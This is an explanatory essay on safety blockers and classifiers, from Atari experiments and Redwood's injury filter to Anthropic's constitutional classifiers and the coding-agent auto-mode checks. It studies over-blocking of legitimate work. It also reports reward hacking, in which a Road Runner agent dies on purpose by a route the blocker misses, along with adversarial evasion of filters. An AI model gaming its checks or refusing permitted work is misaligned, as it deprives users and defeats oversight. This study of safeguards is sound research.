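Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe that must never happen. In Pong, where the agent moves a paddle to return a ball, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird runs away from a coyote, it was losing a life on the first level. The researchers picked the first two catastrophes because they are easy to recognise. An agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

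Two of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and blocked every catastrophic move. The network then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The network for Pong had two hidden layers of only ten units each.

Ordinary training gives a network no special reason to avoid misses, so the researchers added caution afterwards by setting the threshold. Starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn gives roughly the widest blocked class that the agent can tolerate. Starting high and lowering the threshold only until the misses stop would give the narrowest blocked class that seemed safe on the examples, leaving no margin for dangers not in those examples.

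In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell by a factor of 50, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the aim was to have none.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that were free to cause catastrophes but received a large penalty for each one. The blocked agents seemed to improve faster and scored better, so blocking did not noticeably hold them back. However, the researchers do not report how many harmless actions their blockers stopped.

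The agents that only received penalties never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. After an agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic moves only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its preferred move. A blocker for an agent that keeps learning therefore has to stay on permanently, even if the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

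The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. One of these had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so it was trying to get in. The blocker stopped every attempt by every agent, and all of them still mastered the game.

In Space Invaders, the blocker made it impossible for a player to shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that their agent used this trick, and blocking it did not lower the agent's score. But it might have lowered a more skilled agent's score. An experiment compares only the policies that particular agents learned, not the best ones available, so it measures no loss when a blocker forbids a useful action that no agent has discovered.

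### The price of a person's time

How long does a person have to watch? Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula:

T = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the network needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

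The figure is this low because an untrained agent enters the forbidden zone very often. A trained agent attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples from one would have taken the overseers 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

Some games need even more oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and it might need 100 million frames to reach them all. At 0.8 seconds per frame, oversight would take about two and a half years. Careful agents need more oversight time than clumsy ones, which is a problem because clumsy agents are undesirable where a real catastrophe is possible.

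Blocking also changes which examples the person sees. In Space Invaders, the agent started on the left. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and hardly ever passed under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples this way would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

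Blocking a broader class of actions could save much of this labour, because the agent attempts those actions more often. Suppose an agent attempts a catastrophe once every 100,000 frames but comes close once every 1,000. If the person labels every close approach as dangerous, collecting 120 examples takes about 27 hours instead of 110 days. This assumes that the broader class needs no more examples than the narrow one, which is plausible if its boundary is simpler. Close approaches are also much safer to collect than attempted catastrophes, because no harm is done if the overseer reacts too late.

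### A death that the blocker did not recognise

The Road Runner figure of 0.0001 comes from the researchers' later blocker. An earlier one failed badly because of a flaw in the game's scoring. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second, which takes a long time to master. Learning agents often discover this and die on purpose.

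The early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and for a long time few birds died. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. A bird in that position looks different from a bird anywhere else, which is presumably why the network did not detect the danger.

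To repair the network, the researchers went through the 20,000 frames in the training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again. The average death rate, which the early blocker had already reduced by a factor of 2.5, fell by another factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

Yudkowsky had described this kind of failure in general terms in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If designers forbid the plan a system judges best, its next-best plan may be the most similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover. In his example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When its programmers forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid every listed drug, it starts looking for a new one, and when they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay people to do so. Each prohibition works until the AI becomes capable enough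 to think of another option.

The article gives three conditions for expecting this: the system searches for whatever serves its goal, it has too many options for anyone to list every plan similar to a forbidden one, and its designers cannot state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because one can check every square. Pong nearly fails it too. Its catastrophe depends only on the paddle's height, which leaves little room for an unfamiliar way of causing it, whereas in Road Runner the agent can die in many ways.

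A wider blocked class could have saved the bird. Suppose the blocker had stopped every move that left the bird within a certain distance of the coyote, including standing still while the coyote approached. The coyote has to come close to kill, so this class would include every death by coyote. The agent would still look for the nearest unblocked strategy, but it would now find a harmless one, staying just outside that distance. The agent would still press against the boundary, but a wide margin keeps the actions just beyond the boundary from being catastrophic.

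But the early blocker's boundary had a hole in a part of the screen that its examples did not properly cover, and widening a class does not necessarily close its holes. A lower threshold would have helped only if the corner frames had scored higher than most harmless frames, which is doubtful for such an unusual position. Broader labels would have helped only if the network had applied them at the top of the screen. The distance rule would work because it uses positions instead of pictures, but somebody would have had to write a program to find the bird and the coyote.

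A blocker that stops unfamiliar situations might also have caught the trick. But it would have stopped much else too, because an agent that plays for 16 million frames sees many things that don't appear in 20,000 frames. Arbital still recommends moving in this direction, towards conservative concepts and away from lists of forbidden strategies.

In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano agreed with the basic point but doubted that anyone would build an AI that maximises one thing subject to ad hoc penalties, because the approach looked hopeless to him. The Road Runner agent was a small system of that kind. The game kept rewarding death, so any way of dying that the blocker did not recognise earned the agent points.

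### Training a blocker on a planner's mistakes

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the human labour, including agents that learn a model of their surroundings. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019). Their agent first learned to predict the results of its actions, then used the predictions to plan. A person oversaw the agent, and a network learned from the person's decisions which actions to block. They compared this network with one that learned from a person overseeing an ordinary trial-and-error agent, as in the Atari study.

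One of their test environments was a small island where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into the water. The table shows each blocker's performance on examples it had not seen in training. "Caught" is the share of dangerous actions that the blocker stopped, and "justified" is the share of stopped actions that were dangerous.

| Steps overseen by a person | Planner: caught | Planner: justified | Trial and error: caught | Trial and error: justified |
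|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 69% | 98% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 80% | 100% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

With little data, both blockers caught nearly every harmful action, but they did it by blocking far too much. With 500 steps of data, nearly half of the actions the trial-and-error blocker stopped were harmless. More data mainly reduced the needless blocking, so in this small world a blocker needed much less data to catch harmful actions than to avoid blocking harmless ones.

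Prakash and colleagues then trained agents with the blockers that had learned from 1,000 steps. On the island, catastrophes fell from 188 without a blocker to 157 with one for an ordinary agent, and from 100 to 22 for an agent that began with the planner. In a simpler grid with fire squares, they fell from 162 to 54 for the ordinary agent and from 49 to 7 for the agent that began with the planner.

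Agents that began with the planner reached the maximum reward in both worlds, with or without a blocker, and reached it faster with one. About a fifth of the actions the island blocker stopped in the test were harmless, so over-blocking at that rate did not lower these agents' final reward.

The 22 catastrophes are harder to reconcile with the table, where the same blocker caught 100% of dangerous actions. Presumably the agents later met situations that the test examples did not include. A perfect result on a test set is weak evidence of how a blocker will perform while the agent's behaviour is still changing, as was already clear from the Road Runner blocker.

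### A filter for injuries in stories

In 2021, the non-profit Redwood Research set out to build a more ambitious blocker for text. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) described the aim as a "conservative" classifier, which must never pass a dangerous output but may reject harmless ones as long as the quality of the system's work does not noticeably suffer.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any new injury to a character. A second model, the filter, scored each proposed sentence for injury. If the score was above the threshold, the writing model produced another sentence, up to 100 times.

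The team widened the blocked class in two ways. They treated every training example that a labeller marked "unsure" as an injury, and they chose the lowest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged. This threshold was about 0.002, so the filter rejected a sentence if it estimated even a 0.2% chance of an injury. The team measured quality by asking people whether they preferred filtered or unfiltered sentences, counting ties as half a win. A score of 50% means that filtering did not reduce quality, and the team required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above 48%.

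The test set contained 100,033 texts, and 2,447 of them (2.4%) described an injury. The final filter missed 2 of these and rejected 24.5% of the harmless texts. Raters preferred its output about 49% of the time.

By these figures, most of the texts the filter rejected were harmless. It rejected 24.5% of the 97,586 harmless texts, or about 23,900, along with 2,445 that described injuries. About 91% of its rejections were therefore mistakes, though readers barely noticed. Of the roughly 73,700 texts it accepted, 2 described an injury, or about one in 37,000, compared with one in 41 without the filter.

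The mistakes did little harm because the writing model could propose another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues found that the filter rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, so the model needed 2 to 2.5 attempts on average for each one that passed.

That share is about twice the 25% of random texts that the filter rejected, because difficult stories take more attempts. Suppose the filter rejects 18% of sentences for nine stories in ten, and 90% for the tenth, which is mid-sword fight. It then rejects 25% of first attempts on average. Each ordinary story needs about 1.2 attempts and each sword-fight story needs 10, so the sword-fight stories account for nearly half of all attempts, and the overall share of rejections is 52%.

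### How much the 49% proves

An average preference of 49% could still mean that the filter badly damaged a few stories, because most of the stories contain no danger. Shlegeris noted this problem early in the project. Fewer than 1% of randomly chosen excerpts from fan fiction are at all likely to continue with an injury, so the comparison mostly measures whether a filtered model can do well where doing well is extremely easy. If the filter ruined every sentence in 2% of stories and made no difference to the rest, raters would prefer the filtered version 0% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, for an average of 49%.

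Nothing suggests that the losses were this concentrated, and the result was also close to what chance could produce with no loss. Still, anyone who wanted to use such a filter for war stories would need to test it separately on war stories. Shlegeris mentions the option of judging quality only on excerpts where the original author had included an injury.

Resampling also makes false positives slightly dangerous. Every rejection leads to another attempt, and every attempt is another chance for a miss. Let q be the share of proposed sentences that describe an injury in a particular story, m the filter's miss rate and f its false-positive rate. If the error rates are the same for every story, the share of accepted sentences that describe an injury is

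qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

For an average story, with q = 2.4%, this is about 3 in 100,000. For a story where 90% of proposed sentences describe an injury, it is about 1%. If the filter rejected 90% of harmless sentences instead of 24.5%, and still missed just as many injuries, that 1% would rise to about 7%. Extra caution is therefore worthwhile only if it catches more injuries, even when the number of attempts doesn't matter. A filter that falls back on a fixed safe sentence doesn't have this problem.

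As a partial remedy, Shlegeris suggests making the filter stricter each time it rejects a sentence for the same story. If the filter rejects the first 99 attempts as dangerous and accepts the hundredth, that acceptance is unusually likely to be a mistake.

### Looking for failures on purpose

A filter that rarely misses on ordinary text can still have failures that are easy to find. Ziegler and colleagues also paid people to look for injurious texts that the filter would accept, and measured how long it took to find each one. They did this before and after training the filter on failures that people had found earlier.

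| | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| With a software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The extra training roughly doubled the time. It made no measurable difference on ordinary text, where the filter missed 2 injuries both before and after. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement, since showing that a miss rate is very low takes a great many examples.

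The first public announcement of these results was upbeat, but a few months later Daniel Ziegler (dmz, 2022) published a more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The project had aimed for a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and it "fell well short of that target". Failures still turned up in random samples, and the extra training had not removed the worst ones. One researcher needed about 40 minutes to produce a text in which a character unmistakably dies, yet the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, below the threshold for blocking it. The team added a note to the announcement and said it regretted giving a misleading impression.

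dmz does not treat the project as proof that such filters can't work. The models were small, and most of the failures that the team trained on were borderline cases, so it is not surprising that glaring ones survived. He also suspects that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the texts that the testers wrote, which would make the doubled times look better than they were.

He also regrets the choice of catastrophe. The filter could fail simply by misinterpreting a sentence, and researchers would have learned little about safety from using a larger model to reduce such failures. He would have preferred a catastrophe that only a capable system could cause. The team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks in which a program can check for failures automatically, so it moved on to those.

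In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing." The team had used the same broad definition of an injury for training and testing, which made C almost as wide as B and left the filter no margin. Ziegler said the team should have defined the catastrophe narrowly, as a clear injury, and used a broader definition for training.

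The two misses were both doubtful cases. In one, a character remarks that a man did not look so good when they last met, and in the other, a sentence hints that somebody died in an earlier life. Neither would have counted under a narrow definition, and the filter would have scored perfectly on the test. But the death that took 40 minutes to find would still have counted, so even blocking the broader class did not catch every clear injury.

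### What made the class learnable and the mistakes cheap

The two studies used the same basic method, so their results differed mainly because of what the classifiers had to recognise and what the agents could do when an action was blocked.

In Pong, a catastrophe depends only on where the paddle is and whether it is about to move down, so even a tiny network could withstand an agent trying to get past it. The Space Invaders rule is nearly as simple, since it depends on whether the agent is about to fire at a barrier. In Road Runner, the rule "do not touch the coyote" is simple to state, but the network had to recognise violations in pictures of many different scenes.

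Injuries in stories are much harder to identify, because a sentence can imply one without mentioning it. No simple rule covers them, and the filter needed 166,210 labelled texts. But many texts were obviously harmless, and about three quarters of the harmless texts scored below 0.002, so the filter could reject everything even slightly doubtful and still leave plenty. This made caution possible even though the dangerous class was more complex than in Pong.

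The story filter also had an easier opponent. The Road Runner agent kept learning while the blocker was running, and it gained points whenever it found a hole in the blocker. The writing model did not learn from the filter's decisions, so the filter's misses were accidents. Shlegeris had planned a second stage, in which a writing model would be trained with the filter's scores as its reward. That would have rewarded the model for finding sentences that the filter wrongly accepted, and the miss rate might have risen above 2 in 2,447. The times in the table are a better guide to what a model that searches for holes would find.

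False positives did little harm because each task had an easy substitute for a blocked action. In Pong, the blocker moved the paddle up instead, and the agent could master the game without moving it to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent made the same move without firing. In Road Runner, the agent chose again, and the blocker never stopped the action it rated least dangerous, so at least one action was always available. For the stories, almost any sensible sentence could serve as a substitute.

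Filan pointed out to Ziegler that a story can continue in countless ways that are about equally good, whereas a Go player has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed that this freedom had made it easier to maintain quality, and guessed that on a task with less freedom, such a cautious filter would significantly reduce quality. Ziegler and colleagues also credit much of their reliability to the strict threshold, and say that further work has to test whether other writing tasks would allow such a strict threshold.

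The extreme case is a question with only one good answer, such as the line that completes a proof. A filter that wrongly rejects 25% of harmless answers would reject the only good answer to a quarter of such questions, and trying again would not help, because the filter always gives the same text the same score.

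## Broad safeguards on deployed models

Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences was acceptable for the injury filter because a story can continue in many ways. Companies that offer AI models to the public use similar filters, but their users include chemists, doctors and security engineers, who often need one particular answer. For these filters, the action is the model's reply and the situation is the conversation before it. C includes replies that would help someone make a chemical weapon.

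### From a written list to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such a filter for its Claude models. Training starts with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. The published one covers chemical weapons. It forbids any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly, as well as help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks.

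The permitted list is much longer than the forbidden one. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as how batteries and fireworks work, and very basic information about chemical weapons. It also includes other crimes, such as counterfeiting money, because this filter is meant to block only chemical weapons content. Some entries, such as purifying natural gas or developing a release system for a computer program, only sound like forbidden ones.

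A language model not trained to refuse then writes requests and answers on the subjects in both lists. Another model removes any refusals. The team translates and rewords the examples, disguises some of them, adds ordinary requests from contractors and trains two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request, while the other scores the model's reply as it appears and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

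The permitted list is a rough written description of G, the actions that a blocker has to leave alone. Sharma and colleagues found that training on examples from this list made the classifiers over 40% better at stopping attacks. The examples show only what to allow, but they help because the team sets the thresholds according to how many harmless requests the classifiers refuse. A classifier that recognises harmless requests more reliably can have a lower threshold and so block more attacks.

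The safeguards block much more than instructions for a weapon. They block purchases and laboratory steps that may be harmless by themselves, because someone making a weapon could ask about them one at a time. They also block every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the coded messages contain, and any text the classifier cannot interpret. Recognising that a message is in code is much easier than decoding it, so the broader rule is simpler, but it also blocks harmless requests from people who enjoy puzzles.

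This blocker can reduce the danger even if it misses a lot, because making such a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with the model's full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Without a blocker, a 50-step project then succeeds about 8% of the time. If the blocker halves the detail in 40% of the answers, the average chance of success per step falls to 77%, and the project succeeds about twice in a million attempts. This calculation is crude, since a real person can ask again when a step fails. It also doesn't apply to catastrophes that take a single action, like the ones in the Atari games.

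### How the refusal rate fell

The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website. The team had built it to resist a large group of paid attackers, and it was far too cautious for everyday use. An improved version refused about 1.74%. A third, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It stopped 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

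Sharma and colleagues achieved this by lengthening the permitted list, resetting the thresholds, varying the training examples more and using a smaller model as the classifier. They chose the thresholds much as Ziegler's team did for the injury filter. They set limits on needless refusals, such as an increase of at most 0.5 points on one set of conversations, then picked the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. They therefore largely chose the false-positive rate, while the miss rate depended on how well the classifiers performed within those limits.

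Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They measure misses by counting the serious failures that paid testers found.

| Version | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for request and reply | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
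| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one if needed | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, costlier classifier if needed | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

In the older design, one classifier checks only the situation and the other checks only the action. But C consists of pairs of situations and actions, and a reply can look harmless without the question. A classifier that checked both together refused about half as much real traffic. It also used a larger model to check the replies, which required more compute and may explain part of the improvement.

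The probe in the last version is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Because the probe scores a reply piece by piece and a single high score can stop it, longer replies are more likely to trigger a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the scores over 16 consecutive pieces of text during training and using a running average after that. Even so, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

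They contrast the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, so most of the drop came before the new ideas were added. One likely reason is that they set the thresholds of both designs to refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations, a stricter limit than the earlier team used. The saving in computing is much clearer. If the older design still adds about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the final version adds less than 1%. The differences in serious failures could be due to chance, since the last three versions had only eight such failures between them.

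### Which requests count as harmless

To measure needless refusals, researchers need requests they know to be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final classifiers on a month of real traffic and counted everything the classifiers would have refused. That count is a good estimate of needless refusals only if dangerous requests are much rarer than refusals. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught them all, a fifth of the refusals in that month would have been correct.

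Sharma and colleagues also ran tests on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a set of requests for measuring over-refusal. They took chemistry questions from two exam collections, MMLU and the much harder GPQA. These questions are already public, so refusing to answer one is almost certainly a mistake.

The classifiers refused 1.5% of the MMLU chemistry questions and 26% of the GPQA ones. On chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% of requests, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. That is about nine times the average increase of 0.38 points on general traffic. The average is therefore a poor measure of the burden on chemists, whose ordinary work is much closer to C than most people's.

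Some of the 3.4% may have been correct blocks. The team used a language model to pick out these conversations and, according to the published instructions, had it check only whether someone was requesting chemistry information, not whether the request was harmless.

Larger classifiers generally refused fewer of the exam questions while stopping the same share of attacks. This suggests that many refusals came from a poor understanding of chemistry and that better classifiers could avoid them. Earlier training also caused some over-caution. Classifiers built from a model that had already learned to avoid harm performed worse, probably because that model had learned a broader idea of harm that included, for example, any discussion of explosives.

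### One model with two sets of safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic offered one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model for vetted organisations, which apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

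The arrangement began in June with Fable 5. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic decided that this might no longer be enough for Fable 5, because well-funded groups might use the model for dangerous research and because it could now do real scientific work. For example, it outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

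It is much easier to judge whether a request is about biology than whether the answer could help someone make a weapon. Fable 5's safeguards usually blocked a request just for being about biology. According to a description that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI's safeguard instead uses the subject as a first check, and sends only content about biology to a classifier that needs more compute.

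For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a more detailed list in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
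| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Security professionals do this every day, and it deliberately resembles a real attack. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't tell from the text. The verification programmes supply that information.

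Since Anthropic intends to block penetration testing, a blocked test doesn't count as a classifier error. But an authorised test harms nobody, so blocking it is still a false positive. Figures for mistaken blocks can therefore fall while penetration testers still can't use the model for their work.

The third row exists largely to provide a margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to stop requests it knows are likely to be harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

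In June, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the replies were routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. If outsiders treat every reply that gets through inside the margin as a safety failure, the company has to block even more to protect the margin itself.

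### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's figure includes all blocks, justified or not, so it is only an upper bound on the share of sessions with a needless block. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably have little to do with biology or security.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Fable 5's filters appeared "quite sensitive" and could be frustrating, but calls Anthropic's approach consistent. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes how the over-blocking of biology became a running joke, and quotes one observer's complaint that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases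 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These reports show that people were annoyed, but they don't measure how much useful work people lost.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, and that most of the benefit was for health questions and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

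Some of this blocked research is valuable because it involves dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also defends starting with a very broad classifier, because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Saunders and colleagues gave similar advice for the Atari games.

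The cybersecurity safeguards followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the classifiers are better and partly because Anthropic decided to let the model look for flaws in software. The company still sends requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws to its weaker Opus models.

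Both announcements give the percentage by which interventions fell but no miss rate from before or after the change. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new biology classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could serve harmful ends. An 85% cut in fallbacks could come from a more accurate classifier or from a higher threshold, and only a more accurate classifier would achieve it without a loss of safety.

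Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the difference between their test scores shows roughly how much the public safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, so the stricter safeguards lowered the score by about a twelfth. The fallback probably reduced the loss, since an Opus model completed the tasks that Fable's safeguards blocked. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

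For version 5.2, the gap on a test of scientific research is only 0.7 points, 75.3% against 74.6%. Anthropic put the standard error on this test at 3.5 to 4.5 points for version 5.1, so a difference this small could easily be chance. Anthropic lists cybersecurity and protein design scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, so there is no comparison in the areas where the safeguards probably reduce performance most. An earlier test suggests the loss can be large. When Anthropic had Fable 5's safeguards block requests outright instead of passing them on, the model made no progress on a set of offensive security tasks.

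Sending a request to a weaker model serves legitimate users better than refusing it, but it gives an attacker the same help. The switch limits both groups only to the extent that the second model is less capable. In protein design, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. With a gap that small, the switch alone would barely hinder any biologist, whether honest or malicious, so the weaker model needs its own safeguards.

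### Blocking the actions of coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check and block an agent's actions, rather than what it writes to the user. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit code inside its project without a check, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks everything else, such as system commands and web requests, against more than twenty rules, which forbid actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and skipping a review.

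Anthropic's classifier blocks a wide class of actions by default. It treats anything the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up some branches (separate copies of the code) does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch. It also blocks uploads to a team's cloud storage, or to other parts of the company's own code-hosting account, until the user lists those destinations as trusted. Such uploads are routine in many companies, so users have to narrow the blocked class themselves.

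Anthropic has published both error rates for auto mode, the 0.4% false positives and 17% misses given earlier. The false-positive figure comes from 10,000 actions in its employees' sessions. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

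Anthropic's auto mode classifier is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This broader rule is easier to apply because the classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented. It also blocks some transfers that users wanted, but those users lose only a little time.

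When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. A false positive usually leads to one retry. But if the agent reaches the limit on blocks while running unattended, the program stops, so false positives can end an overnight job. The benefit is fewer interruptions for people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

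When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it again reported mainly on misses. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers, auto mode stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. If both had to approve every command, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 under auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

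Anthropic also reports that an outside firm, Apollo Research, helped reduce the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, which could make it more accurate. But Anthropic doesn't give a new false-positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the classifier also became stricter. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a similar mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless actions either mode stopped.

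The August report's closest figure to a false-positive rate comes from a customer, the software company Gusto, where auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at the earlier false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 harmless actions. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how many of the blocks were justified.

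Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich measured both error rates independently and got much worse results. They gave Claude Code 128 versions of four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches and restarting services, and varied how precisely the user described the job and how much damage a mistake could do. Another Claude model labelled each of the agent's 253 actions as harmful or harmless, and people checked the labels. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions (115 of 142) and stopped 20% of the harmless ones (22 of 111).

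Auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check, so the classifier never saw many of these actions. Among the 160 actions of the kind the classifier does check, BestHub reports a miss rate of 70.3% and a false-positive rate of 31.9%. These rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions that auto mode let through unchecked. A lower threshold could not have stopped those 51, because the classifier never scored them.

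The remaining gap between these results and Anthropic's probably reflects the choice of tasks. Most actions in an ordinary session are plainly harmless, so a false-positive rate of 0.4% is achievable. The researchers chose jobs in which a harmless deletion and a harmful one might differ only in what the user intended. An engineer who spends the day on such jobs would be blocked needlessly far more often than average, as a chemist would be by the weapons filter.

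## Choosing how much to block

Anthropic chose its thresholds mainly by deciding how many needless refusals it would accept. Designers can instead weigh the harm of a needless block against the harm of a catastrophe. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is catastrophic, c the cost of blocking a harmless action and L the loss from a catastrophe. On average, allowing the action costs pL and blocking it costs (1 − p)c. Blocking is cheaper when

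pL > (1 − p)c, which gives p > c/(c + L).

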